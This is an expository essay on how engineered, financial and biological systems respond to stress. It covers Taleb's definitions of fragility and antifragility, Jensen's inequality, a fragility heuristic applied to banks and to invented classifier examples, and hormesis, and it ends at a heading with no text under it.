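# Fragile, robust, resilient and antifragile: how engineered systems respond to stress, and whether any AI gains from it

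## The four responses to stress and five questions for telling them apart

Engineers, ecologists and risk analysts often sort systems by what stress does to them. A stressor is anything that disturbs a system, such as a load, a fault, an attack, noisy input or a change in the surroundings. Fragile systems suffer harm, and the harm grows faster than the stress. Robust systems keep performing within a stated range of stress, without harm or gain. Resilient systems lose performance for a while, then adapt or recover their earlier performance. Antifragile systems gain from stress, at least within some range.

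"Antifragile" is the newest of the four terms. Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2011) coined it in *Antifragility*. He proposed that the opposite of a parcel stamped "fragile" is one stamped "please mishandle", whose contents tend to benefit from knocks, rather than an unbreakable one, as people usually assume. His definition requires a benefit only "on average", so an antifragile thing can still occasionally break for good.

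Researchers have since applied the word "antifragile" to cybersecurity, military strategy, software and machine learning. Whether any AI system is antifragile is still an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a gain and what counts as the system.

### One building, four responses

*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2018) illustrates *robust* with a building designed for an earthquake of a particular magnitude. The building works as before after weaker earthquakes, but its performance falls quickly in stronger ones. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it states that magnitude.

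Suppose the builders had used plain, unreinforced brick. A weak tremor would crack some plaster, but one twice as strong would do far more than twice the damage, because at some point a wall comes down. The building is fragile, rather than just easily damaged, because the damage grows out of proportion to the strength of the tremor.

A resilient building takes damage too. It closes, crews repair it, and it reopens some weeks later as strong as before. Its resilience depends on how much it lost and how long it stayed shut.

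An antifragile building would come out of a moderate tremor able to withstand a stronger one. Concrete and steel don't gain strength this way, although bone does under the right amount of load. For a building to improve, it needs people, such as engineers who inspect the cracks after every tremor, find the weak joints and reinforce them beyond the original design. The building and its engineers can then gain from earthquakes as a combined system. Much of the argument about antifragile machines is about whether to count the people who improve them as part of the system.

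Merely surviving stress, even extreme stress, is different again. *Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, gives the example of an ablative heat shield, which protects a spacecraft by burning away. The spacecraft survives, but the shield is no stronger for it and somebody has to replace it.

### Where the list of four comes from

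The wording of the four-way list comes from Red Hat's *From Fragile to Antifragile Software* (2016), in which the software architect Bilgin Ibryam attributed four definitions to Taleb: fragility means loss from disorder, robustness means enduring stress "with no harm nor gain", resilience means adapting to stress and staying the same, and antifragility means benefit from disorder. Ibryam then distinguished robust from resilient software in terms programmers could use. Robust software relies on a buffer fixed in advance, such as a time limit on every network call, while resilient software changes its own behaviour, for instance with a "circuit breaker" that stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing.

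Five years later, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) examined what it would take to certify machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars. The working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways. They quoted Ibryam's four definitions almost word for word to describe how a system can respond to perturbation, and added that they knew of no current AI model that was antifragile.

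The four responses are only loosely attributable to Taleb, whose 2012 book *Antifragile* uses three classes (fragile, robust and antifragile). He describes resilient things as resisting shocks and staying the same, which makes them hard to tell from robust ones. *Military Strategy in a Complex World* (Albino, Friedman and Bar-Yam, 2016) also uses three classes. In it, an attack damages a fragile enemy, leaves a robust one with "much or all of its prior strength", and strengthens an antifragile one.

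Both schemes are reasonable, for different purposes. Robust and resilient systems can be grouped together if the only question is whether stress produces a gain, since neither ends up better than it started. The four-way list separates them, which matters to someone running a hospital in an earthquake zone, because a robust building stays open after an earthquake while a resilient one might close for six weeks.

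### The quarrel over "resilience"

Of the four words, "resilient" has the least settled meaning. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) cites a review comparing 251 definitions of it. Some authors mean an ability, some mean the process of recovery, and some mean a quantity such as the speed of return. The newer phrase "AI resilience" also lacks an agreed meaning. For *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree. A backup team took it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something, while a security team took it to mean treating the agent as a new kind of identity.

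The meaning of "resilience" shifts easily, even within the white paper on certified systems by Delseny and colleagues. Besides the quoted definition, the paper has a whole chapter that uses the word to mean fault tolerance, the ability to keep operating after a fault has occurred. This doesn't require returning to an earlier state. In that chapter, robustness is a property of the machine-learning component, and resilience is a property of the system around it. When an input exceeds what the component can handle, monitors and backup components keep the whole system from failing.

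The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two meanings of resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996). Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists a push away from its equilibrium and how fast it returns. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts into another regime, controlled by different processes. For a marble in a bowl, engineering resilience depends on how steep the sides are, and ecological resilience is how far one can push the marble before it rolls over the rim.

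The two can move in opposite directions. On the dry grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed in intense bursts separated by periods of recovery. The bursts held back the most productive grasses, which tolerate drought poorly, and let deep-rooted, drought-resistant species compete. Ranchers then stocked cattle at a steady, moderate density. The productive grasses took over and output rose, but the land could no longer withstand drought and could suddenly turn to woody shrubs. Holling describes such changes as essentially irreversible.

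Neither of Holling's meanings of resilience quite matches "resilient" in the four-way list. Engineering resilience includes resistance, which the list calls robustness. Ecological resilience measures how much stress a system can withstand, which is closer to the range stated in a claim of robustness than to recovery.

In *Four concepts for resilience* (2015), David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, found that people use "resilience" to mean four things: rebound from trauma, robustness, "graceful extensibility", and network architectures that can keep adapting as conditions change. Graceful extensibility is Woods's term for the opposite of brittleness. A brittle system's performance collapses when events push it past its limits, while a gracefully extensible system stretches by bringing in new resources and new ways of working, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty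 event.

In this sense, resilience already covers much of what Taleb wanted a new word for. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes organisations that run digital infrastructure and accept small failures, even at important times, because the failures show where the limits are. They then hold blameless reviews to build general skills, since the next failure will probably look quite different. Systems of this kind can also "recognize and seize new opportunities". Woods calls such organisations resilient, even though they are better after trouble than before it.

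Some critics concluded that the new word "antifragile" was unnecessary. *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) treats benefit from stress as part of an earlier, more general idea, the adaptive system that evolves together with its stressors. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (2015) classifies antifragility as one type of resilience, alongside elasticity (masking an outside force with resources fixed in advance) and "entelechism" (detecting a disruption and self-repairing).

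The risk analyst Terje Aven was more favourable. In *The Concept of Antifragility* (2015), he compared the idea with the common principles of risk management and judged it an important addition to risk analysis. He valued its attention to how risk and performance change over time, and its point that high performance later requires some variation, uncertainty and risk now. An analyst who scores each disturbance only by its immediate harm will miss this. Holling's ranchers made a similar mistake when they evened out the grazing.

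Flowerday and colleagues list a fifth state, "reliable", for systems that perform well in familiar conditions but have little capacity to adapt beyond them. They added it because many computer systems look strong only while traffic and attackers behave as expected. The category is useful for AI too, since a model can score very well on data that resemble its training data without anyone learning much about how it performs on other data. Simon Fraser University's *Fragile to Antifragile* leaves out robust systems and adds anticipatory ones, which plan for shocks before they arrive.

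An experiment can test whether a system does better because of stress than it would have done without it, but it can't settle which list is right. The narrow sense of "resilient", returning to earlier performance after a disturbance, suits that test best because it leaves "antifragile" to cover all the gains. The cases that follow use this narrow sense.

### Three ways to gain from stress

"Gains from stress" is itself ambiguous. It can mean any of these:

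- Benefit from dose: the system does better with a little stress than with none. Some cells survive better with a trace of a poison than without it, an effect called hormesis.
- Benefit from variability: the system does better on average when stress varies more around the same mean. Grassland that wild herds graze in bursts copes better with drought than grassland under steady, moderate grazing. (Holling gives no totals for the two patterns, so this illustrates the idea and does not measure it.)
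- Benefit from exposure: the system later does better than an otherwise identical one that met less stress. A muscle that has trained lifts more than one that has rested.

Dose and variability are easy to confuse, and a small invented example shows how far apart they can be. Give two systems three levels of stress and score their performance:

| | No stress | Medium stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
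| System A | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| System B | 10 | 6 | 4 |

System A benefits from dose, since it scores 12 under medium stress and 10 under none. But it does not benefit from variability. If stress alternates between none and high, the average stress is still medium, but the average score is 10.5, compared with 12 under steady medium stress.

System B, in contrast, performs worse under any amount of stress than under none. But its performance averages 7 when stress alternates between none and high, and 6 under steady medium stress, so if stress is unavoidable, B does better when it comes unevenly. This is because B's losses flatten out as stress rises, making its performance curve convex (it bends upward). *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) sets out this link between the shape of a dose-response curve and the effect of variance. System B meets Taleb's formal definition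 of antifragility, quoted by Delseny and colleagues, as "a convex response to a stressor or source of harm" over some range. Yet most people who hear that a system "gains from stress" would not expect stress to always hurt it.

A system benefits from exposure only if the stress changes it lastingly, which the table doesn't show. A and B respond to stress on the spot, and the same stress tomorrow would give the same scores. Training, by contrast, physically changes a muscle. *Preparing for Black Swans* (2024), which sets out a programme for antifragile machine learning, is closer to this sense because it identifies antifragile systems by their response to stressors over time.

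Flowerday and colleagues call a system antifragile only if it gains from both variability and exposure. They measure the gain from variability as the "Jensen gain", which is average performance under varying stress minus performance at the average stress. They measure the gain from exposure as the "post-disruption gain", which is the adapted system's performance under a given stress minus the original system's performance under the same stress. Both must be above zero. This standard is strict, and a looser one could be justified because either gain can be worth having alone. But a claim that a system gains from stress is very hard to check if it doesn't specify which gain.

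### Five questions to put to every case

A claim of antifragility becomes testable once it comes with answers to five questions:

1. Where is the system boundary?
2. Which stressor, over what range?
3. How does one measure performance?
4. Which benefit appears, compared with what control?
5. How bad is the worst loss?

The first question is where the system's boundary lies, because moving it can change how the system is classified. Software that survives crashes better each year usually improves because people study the crashes and rewrite it, so Ibryam's Red Hat article places antifragility in the "social-technical system" of programs and people together. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* widens the boundary further by letting a system learn from the failures of other members of its population. A fleet of robots could then gain from a crash that destroyed one of them. For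 AI, the usual choices of system are the trained model alone, the model with its training process, or the organisation around both.

Nothing is antifragile to every kind of stress. A tool that shuts down servers at random can prepare a company for losing servers, but as Ibryam pointed out in the Red Hat article, it does nothing for other kinds of stress. The size of the stress matters just as much, since a load that strengthens a bone would break it if it were large enough. Flowerday and colleagues add that the repair must work for more than the one episode that prompted it. The retest should therefore use a new disturbance of the same kind.

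The choice of measure can reverse the result, as it did on the African grasslands, where ranching looked like a success by yearly output but a failure by survival in drought. Even for a water network, Mentges and colleagues list several possible measures, including the number of working pipes, the share of demand met and water quality. *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* also objects that many supposedly antifragile systems are much less productive than fragile or resilient ones. A system that gains from stress may therefore perform worse under ordinary conditions.

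Claims that a system gains from stress most often fail because they lack a proper control. Flowerday and colleagues analysed recordings from an industrial control test bed under a series of attacks, and found that the process strayed less from normal as the attacks went on (a rank correlation of −0.688, p = 0.007). They took this as evidence that the response varies, but not as proof of adaptive gain. The later attacks may simply have been milder. Showing a benefit from exposure requires a comparison with an identical system that faces the same final test after less stress. Flowerday and colleagues concede that this comparison is rarely possible for a power station, unless someone has built a simulated copy or can reverse the changes. It is easier for AI researchers, because they can copy a model exactly.

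The twin also helps with borderline cases such as automatic scaling, where a service starts extra copies of itself as load rises. By this test, scaling alone is resilience, because once the load falls and the extra copies shut down, a twin that had not gone through the surge would handle the next one equally well. Ibryam's Red Hat article instead counts automatic scaling as a step from resilience to antifragility.

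The worst loss needs its own question because an average can hide it. If a building grows slightly stronger after each of 99 tremors and collapses in the hundredth, its average response may look good even though the collapse could kill everyone inside. For this reason, Flowerday and colleagues insist that safety-critical systems must not "learn" through unrestricted failure and that human safety comes before any gain from disorder. *Position* (2025), which argues for an antifragile approach to AI safety, treats robustness as a safety net because protection against known disturbances makes exploring unknown ones tolerable.

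Avoiding stress can also make the worst loss larger. In eastern Canada in the 1950s and 1960s, insecticide kept down the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers, and saved the paper industry from immediate damage. According to Holling, it also left the forest vulnerable to an outbreak more intense and extensive than any before.

### Training a neural network, then freezing it

For AI, the question of the boundary depends largely on when learning stops. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the kind that Delseny and colleagues consider, engineers assemble a training set of examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The parameters typically start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training program runs a batch of examples through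 the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the answers are from the right ones. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. After a very large number of these steps, the engineers stop training, test the network on examples outside the training set, and put it into service with its parameters fixed. It is now a frozen model, which means that no input, however strange or hostile, changes its parameters.

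This is offline learning, where learning ends before the system enters service. In online learning, the system keeps learning from the data it receives in operation. The language models behind chatbots are also usually frozen while in use. Earlier messages in a conversation affect the next reply, but the parameters don't change.

A frozen model can be fragile or robust, and in principle its performance curve could have a shape that yields a benefit from dose or from variability. It cannot benefit from exposure, because earlier stress doesn't change it. Any benefit from exposure would have to be in a larger system that also includes a store of notes the model can consult, the training process that will produce the next version, or the engineers who collect the failures and decide what to do about them.

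## A porcelain cup and Taleb's mathematical test

A porcelain cup survives thousands of small knocks against saucers and other cups, but one fall onto a stone floor destroys it. In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, Taleb (2012) estimates that a one-foot drop does a cup more than twelve times the harm of a one-inch drop, so it does more harm than twelve one-inch drops covering the same total height. His title comes from a rabbinical story about a king who has sworn to crush his son with a large stone. An adviser suggests breaking the stone and throwing the pebbles, which keeps the oath and spares the son.

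On a graph with the height of the drop along the bottom and the cup's condition up the side, the curve starts almost flat and then falls more and more steeply. A curve that bends downward like this is concave. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, write the same idea as an inequality. Let Π(z) be the harm from a shock of size z, counted as a negative number. Then for a fragile object and any n greater than 1,

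Π(nz) < n Π(z)

as long as a shock of size nz is still too small to break the object outright. If a one-inch drop does 1 unit of harm and a twelve-inch drop does 50, the inequality holds because −50 is less than −12.

Taleb argues that fragile things must respond this way because they have survived many small shocks. Suppose harm were proportional to height, and a fall of one metre broke the cup. Setting it down from a height of one millimetre would then do a thousandth of the fatal damage, and a cup set down ten times a day would last about a hundred days. Real cups last for years, so the small knocks must do disproportionately little harm. Taleb makes the same point about earthquakes. Close to 8,000 tremors below magnitude 2 occur every day, and these must be harmless for fragile things to survive. The argument covers only things that have already come through many small shocks, and it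 leaves out ordinary wear. A shoe sole loses rubber roughly in proportion to the distance walked, so the harm does not accelerate in the way that Taleb calls fragile.

For a cup, the first of the five questions has a simple answer: the system is the cup alone, without the potter who might study the pieces and make the next one thicker. The stressor is a drop from any height up to the one that breaks the cup, the measure is the cup's condition afterwards, and the worst loss is the whole cup. The cup gains none of the three benefits. A small drop doesn't improve it, drops from varying heights harm it more than the same number of drops from their average height, and a cup that has fallen before is no stronger than a new one.

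### Convex responses and Jensen's inequality

In a 2013 letter to *Nature*, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, Taleb defined fragility as "an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor", which plots as a concave curve. Antifragility is the opposite, a convex response "that leads to more benefit than harm". People often quote the definition with an extra limit, "for some range of variation". The galley proof of the letter lacks those words, but Taleb's technical work includes the limit. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022), a paper on cancer treatment, confines antifragility to a specific range of variation and to a single random variable. Without such a limit, the definition would cover very little, because few real curves bend the same way along their whole length.

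The link between the bend of a curve and the effect of variability is a theorem that the mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For a convex function f and a varying quantity X,

average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X)

and for a concave function the inequality points the other way. One can see why by drawing a convex curve, marking two points on it and joining them with a straight line. The midpoint of the line is the average of the two results. The point on the curve directly below it is the result at the average of the two inputs. Since a convex curve sags below any such line, the average result is the higher of the two. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) describes the effect as stretching: a strictly convex function spreads out the high values more than the low ones, which pulls the average up.

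Roads near capacity are a familiar case. Taleb points out that traffic is much slower with 90,000 cars in one hour and 110,000 in the next than with 100,000 in each hour. The average is the same, but each extra car adds more delay than the one before it, so a planner who knows only the average will underestimate journey times.

Forecasters make the same mistake when they treat an uncertain number as if it were certain. In an example from Taleb and Douady, a government expects unemployment of 9% and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, so the forecast is 112.5 billion too low even though the government predicted average unemployment correctly.

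### Fragility as a property of the left tail

Jensen's inequality only concerns averages, and the owner of a cup cares less about its average condition than about whether it breaks. For this reason Taleb and Douady base their formal definition on the worst results alone. Picture all possible results on a line, with bad ones on the left and good ones on the right, and choose two points. One is a reference point Ω near the centre. The other, K, lies further left and marks the level at which the thing counts as broken. The definition then uses two quantities:

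- s⁻ is the average shortfall below Ω, with every result above Ω counted as zero. It measures how widely the results spread on the bad side.
- ξ is the same average shortfall, but it counts only results below K. It measures how much of the bad side is disastrous.

Fragility at K is the rate at which ξ grows with s⁻, written ∂ξ/∂s⁻. A thing is fragile if a small increase in ordinary variation leads to much more disaster.

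A bell curve shows the size of this effect. If the breaking point is two standard deviations below the centre and the curve becomes 10% wider, the spread s⁻ rises by 10%, but the disastrous part ξ rises by about 56%. If the breaking point is three standard deviations below the centre, ξ rises by about 140%. An engineer who slightly underestimates how much loads vary will therefore badly underestimate how often, and how far, they exceed the limit. Taleb and Douady conclude that bridges, nuclear plants and bank balance sheets, which people make robust up to a fixed level, are especially fragile to mistakes about what they will face.

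Nobody has a table of probabilities for the future conditions of a particular cup, but one can usually find out how a cup responds to drops, or a house to earthquakes. Taleb and Douady call fragility that comes from an outside source of stress "inherited", and prove two theorems about it. Let X be the source of stress, again with the bad side on the left, and let Y = φ(X) be the result for the system. They show in their "fragility transfer theorem" that Y is more fragile than X exactly when a weighted sum of the curvature of φ, taken over everything below Ω, is negative, which means that φ is concave there on weighted average.

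The second result, the "fragility exacerbation theorem", identifies those places. If K is far enough to the left (for a bell curve, more than 1.585 standard deviations below the centre), the weights are positive throughout the tail. A response that is concave in the tail and straight from there to the centre then always makes the system more fragile than its source. Closer to the centre, the weights change sign, and a concave bend there can make the system less fragile.

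The theory is useful in practice because one can tell that a concave response will make the consequences of an extreme event worse without knowing how likely the event is. However, the theorems only compare a system with its source of stress and don't establish whether the system is fragile enough to worry about.

Taleb and Douady define robustness as an upper limit on fragility. A distribution is "b-robust" below K if its fragility at K, and at every lower level, is at most some number b. A bettor who can't lose more than the stake is robust in this sense, and so is the owner of an insured house, who can lose only what the policy doesn't cover. Choosing b takes judgement, and Taleb and Douady describe the acceptable amount as one that somebody "subjectively" considers negligible.

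### Four kinds of payoff

Taleb and Douady sort all responses into four types according to their tails. A tail is fat when extreme results are relatively common and thin when they are rare or impossible.

| Type | Losses | Gains | Shape of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, type 1 | Fat tail | Fat tail | Concave for losses, convex for gains |
| Fragile, type 2 | Fat tail | Thin tail | Concave |
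| Robust | Thin tail | Thin tail | Convex for losses, concave for gains |
| Antifragile | Thin tail | Fatter tail than for losses | Convex |

The table's four rows don't match the list of fragile, robust, resilient and antifragile, because two are fragile and none is resilient. A payoff assigns one result to each level of stress, without reference to time, so it cannot represent a building that closes for six weeks and then reopens. Taleb and West reject the word "resilience" as "vague and even confusing", because other writers have used it both for resisting stress and for gaining from it. Recovery still matters, and studying it requires a measure that includes time.

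Taleb and Douady class a gambler's position as fragile (type 1) if it carries equal chances of enormous winnings and enormous losses, even though the gambler gains from some surprises.

### Why large gains are not enough

Antifragility, then, is more than the reverse of fragility. A financial option shows why. Suppose an investor pays $5 for the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share for $100 a year from now. If the share ends the year at $100 or less, the investor does nothing and loses the $5. If it ends at $140, the investor buys it for $100 and has gained $35 after subtracting the price of the option.

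If the share is certain to end at $100, the investor loses $5. If it has equal chances of ending at $60 or $140, the investor either loses $5 or gains $35, for an average gain of $15. The average share price is the same in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from variability, and the investor still can't lose more than $5. The seller of the option has the opposite payoff, which is concave, with a small certain gain in calm conditions and no limit on the loss.

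A different investor buys the same option and also buys the share itself for $100. At $60 this investor loses $45, made up of $40 on the share and $5 on the option. At $140 the investor gains $75. The average is again +$15, and the result at a steady $100 is again −$5. The two positions benefit equally from variability, because adding a straight line to a curve doesn't change how it bends. But if the company fails, the investor who holds both loses $105, and if most of that was borrowed, they may be unable to invest again.

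The formal definition therefore has two parts, and Taleb and Douady write that antifragility "cannot be summarized in one single figure". For a response to be antifragile over a range, they require it to be b-robust below the centre, which Taleb and West put more simply as "to do well one must first survive". It must also respond to extra spread on the good side at least as strongly as its source does, after adjusting for scale.

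### The detection rule

Applying the full definition takes some knowledge of the tails, which is usually what people lack. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, offer a shortcut that needs only three measurements:

H = [f(a − d) + f(a + d)]/2 − f(a)

Here f is performance, a is a middle level of stress and d is a step in either direction. A system is fragile if H is clearly negative, robust if H is near zero, and antifragile if H is positive. When f measures something bad, such as debt, the signs are reversed. Taleb and Douady's own version of H is a ratio, which they compare with 1. H is the Jensen gap when stress is at a − d half the time and at a + d the other half. Researchers have since measured the same gap in teams of language models.

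The rule is appealing because it can work even with a poor model. Taleb compares such a model to an inaccurate tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. Similarly, a bank's model may misestimate the bank's losses but still show whether they accelerate. This depends on some conditions, for instance that the model's error doesn't change direction across the range.

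The working paper applied the rule to 12 large American banks, using a scenario of almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. In one worked example, a bank ends with a capital ratio of 1.639%. With slightly worse growth the ratio would be 0.373%, and with slightly better growth 2.835%. The average of those two is 1.604%, so H is −0.035 and the bank is slightly fragile. Ranking the banks by H gave a different order from ranking them by loss of capital. Bank 3 had only the seventh-largest loss but was the most fragile to changes in growth, while Bank 6 had the second-largest loss and ranked eighth for fragility. A regulator who looked only at losses would have missed how quickly Bank 3 would deteriorate in a somewhat deeper recession.

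### Two invented classifiers

The same rule works for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. Suppose someone adds random noise to the photographs at three levels and records the percentage that each of two classifiers gets right:

| | Noise 0 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 95 | 93 | 85 | −3 |
| Classifier Q | 95 | 70 | 60 | +7.5 |

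For P, the average of 95 and 85 is 90, which is 3 below 93. For Q, the average of 95 and 60 is 77.5, which is 7.5 above 70. By the rule, P is fragile and Q is antifragile.

Yet noise harms Q at every dose, just as stress always harmed System B, and Q does no better than P at any level in the table. Even when the noise alternates between 0 and 0.2, the condition that favours Q, P averages 90 and Q averages 77.5. On these numbers P is the better choice, even though it is the fragile classifier.

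The arithmetic is correct, and the oddity comes from what H leaves out. For a small step d, the standard approximation of a smooth curve is

f(a ± d) ≈ f(a) ± d f′(a) + ½ d² f″(a)

where f′ is the slope and f″ is the curvature. When one averages the plus and minus versions, the slope terms cancel, and H comes to about ½ d² f″(a). So H contains no information about whether performance is rising or falling. Q's positive H is a real benefit from variability, but not a benefit from dose or from exposure.

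The bank study contains a real case of the same kind. Bank 11 lost 13.3 percentage points of its capital ratio in the adverse scenario, the fourth-largest loss of the twelve. Slightly worse growth would have increased the loss by 1.63 points, while slightly better growth would have reduced it by 1.68. Its H was therefore +0.025, and Taleb and colleagues list it among the "antifragile outcomes". They attribute this to credit losses shrinking a bank's assets, which props up the ratio of capital to assets. Bank 11 still lost capital with every step down in growth, but slightly less each time.

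### Every floor produces a convex stretch

A positive H is common, because most measures of performance have a floor. A classifier that chooses among ten equally common classes gets about 10% right by guessing, so once noise has hidden everything in the picture, more noise can't lower its accuracy much. A curve that falls steeply and then levels out is convex where it levels out, because it bends upward there. Taleb and West describe the same pattern in responses to drugs, which are convex near any floor and concave near any ceiling.

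Classifier P has such a stretch too, further along. Suppose that someone continues the test with stronger noise:

| Noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of P | 95 | 93 | 85 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| H, with steps of 0.1 | | −3 | −8.5 | −2.5 | +7.5 | +5 | |

P changes from fragile to antifragile somewhere between noise levels of 0.3 and 0.4, at about the point where it stops being useful. The label changes only because the noise has already done most of its damage.

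Even the porcelain cup passes the test if the drops are high enough. Suppose identical cups survive any drop below 50 centimetres and shatter at anything higher. If every drop is from 60 centimetres, none survives. If half are from 20 centimetres and half from 100, the average height is still 60 but half the cups survive, so H is positive. Taleb and Douady exclude this case by applying their inequality only up to the breaking point. Their restriction is sensible, but it requires locating the breaking point first, which is easy for a cup and much harder for a classifier whose accuracy declines gradually.

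The full definition handles these cases better than H does. Accuracy can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a classifier whose curve levels out at both ends has the shape in the robust row of the payoff table. "Robust" is a generous word for Q, which loses 25 points at the first dose of noise. Q is in that row because accuracy is bounded, though the harm from a wrong answer may not be, for instance when the classifier fails to recognise a pedestrian. The choice of K also helps. If a user counts accuracy below 65 as failure, Q never fails under steady noise of 0.1 but fails half the time when the noise alternates between 0 and 0.2, even though the alternation raises its average accuracy.

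Convexity alone is therefore weak evidence that a system gains from stress in the everyday sense, which requires a benefit from dose or from exposure.

### Objections and replies

Some experts called Taleb's measure trivial, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb: To Prevail in an Uncertain World, Get Convex* (2013). He restated it, partly for fun, with "incomprehensible theorems that would take half a day (for a professional) to understand", and reports that the experts then took him seriously. Their objection is fair to the detection rule, which is simple arithmetic on a result from 1906, although a test meant for regulators can reasonably be simple. It is less fair to the theorems about the left tail, which go beyond averages.

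Taleb's letter to *Nature* replied to a critic, Michael Shermer, who had reviewed his book there. Taleb complained that Shermer treated antifragility as derived from data, when the relation between fragility, convexity and disorder is mathematical. He added that one can measure an item's fragility without knowing its history or predicting rare events. The first claim is right about the theorems, but they establish only what follows if a response is concave. People must still measure or model whether a particular bank or classifier has a concave response. The banks' values of H came from a stress-test model, and Taleb and colleagues accept that a bend in the results might be a real feature of the bank or a sign that the model needs work.

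The finance blog Falkenblog (2019) raises a more damaging objection, that the usual examples of antifragility have little to do with convex payoffs. Jonathan Haidt's book *The Coddling of the American Mind* applies the term to children's unstructured play, the immune system and early exposure to peanuts, and other writers point to bones that grow denser under load. Falkenblog classes all of these as hormesis, or benefit from a small dose of a stressor. The owner of an option benefits from volatility because the payoff is convex, without becoming any stronger.

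Taleb and West treat these as aspects of one property. They list fifteen kinds of disorder, including variability, stressors, error and time, and state that a positive response to one implies a positive response to all the others. Classifier Q is a counterexample if H is the measure, because it benefits from variability but is always harmed by the stressor itself. The claim is easier to defend for the left tail, where the spread s⁻ increases both when stress becomes more varied and when all of it becomes more severe, so one measure can capture both. Falkenblog's distinction still holds for averages, which are the subject of most published claims of antifragility.

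The test's result can also depend on the scale used to measure the response. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* requires a precise quantity for the response, without which its analysis can't apply, but two precise measures of the same results can disagree. Take a classifier with accuracies of 95, 90 and 84 at the three noise levels. In accuracy, H is −0.5. If one counts right answers per mistake instead, the scores are 19, 9 and 5.25, and H is about +3.1. Both measures rank the three results in the same order, yet the classifier is fragile by the first and antifragile by the second. The test should therefore use a quantity whose average means something to the user. Accuracy qualifies, since average accuracy over equal batches of photographs gives the total number of right answers. Average right answers per mistake doesn't measure anything most users would want.

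A property that holds over one range, for one measure, may not describe a whole system. Taleb's technical papers are careful about this. Taleb and West write of "local" fragility, and Taleb and Douady warn that one exposure can be more fragile than another at one breaking point and much less fragile at a more distant one. Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Fragility*, found something similar when measuring the fragility of urban areas exposed to wildfire, where even small differences in how they defined failure led to different measures and policy implications. Taleb's popular writing is much looser. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile* lists taxi drivers, the Mafia, religion and ancient Phoenicia among the things the book calls antifragile, and complains that the book's message is hard to pin down.

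The short label "antifragile" is harmless for the investor who bought only the option, since the payoff doesn't bend downward at any share price and the loss can't exceed $5. Bank 11 is more typical. Its H was positive for growth, but −0.049 for changes in the growth of its lending and −0.212 when lending growth, credit losses and income moved together. Its capital ratio responded convexly to small changes in growth around a severe recession, yet calling Bank 11 antifragile would mislead anyone with money in it.

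## Small doses of poison and ventilators that vary each breath

Some living things, unlike a cup or a bank, do better with a little of a stressor that would kill them in larger amounts. In the late 1880s, Hugo Schulz, working in Greifswald, Germany, found that many poisons stimulated yeast metabolism at low concentrations but suppressed it at high ones. His finding is an early example of hormesis, in which a low dose of a harmful agent improves some function and a high dose impairs it. A graph of the function against the dose rises to a peak and then falls, like an upside-down U.

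### Repair that overshoots

Cells constantly produce a little reactive oxygen as they turn food into energy, and it can damage DNA, proteins and membranes. *The Hormesis Concept* (Bondy, 2023) describes how a slight rise in reactive oxygen can protect the cell. The rise activates a protein called Nrf2, which moves into the nucleus and switches on a set of genes for antioxidant enzymes. If the cell makes more of these enzymes than it needs to counter the small rise, it is left with extra protection. A large dose causes damage faster than the enzymes can prevent it.

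*Hormesis: a fundamental concept in biology* (2014) describes hormesis through both repair that overshoots and direct stimulation, where the agent improves a function without first upsetting the cell. Both routes produce gains of about the same size. Calabrese and Mattson (2017), in *How does hormesis impact biology, toxicology, and medicine?*, conclude that the organism's finite resources for extra growth or repair limit these gains.

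The word also covers two different benefits. One is a direct effect of a low dose, as when yeast grows faster in dilute disinfectant. The other is protection against a later, higher dose. In the 1980s Sheldon Wolff's laboratory found that human white blood cells given a low dose of radiation had fewer mutations from a later, higher dose than they would have had without the first. This protection usually lasts only several days to a week, though Calabrese and Mattson cite experiments that extended similar protection to six or eight weeks in rodents.

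### How large the gain is, and how common

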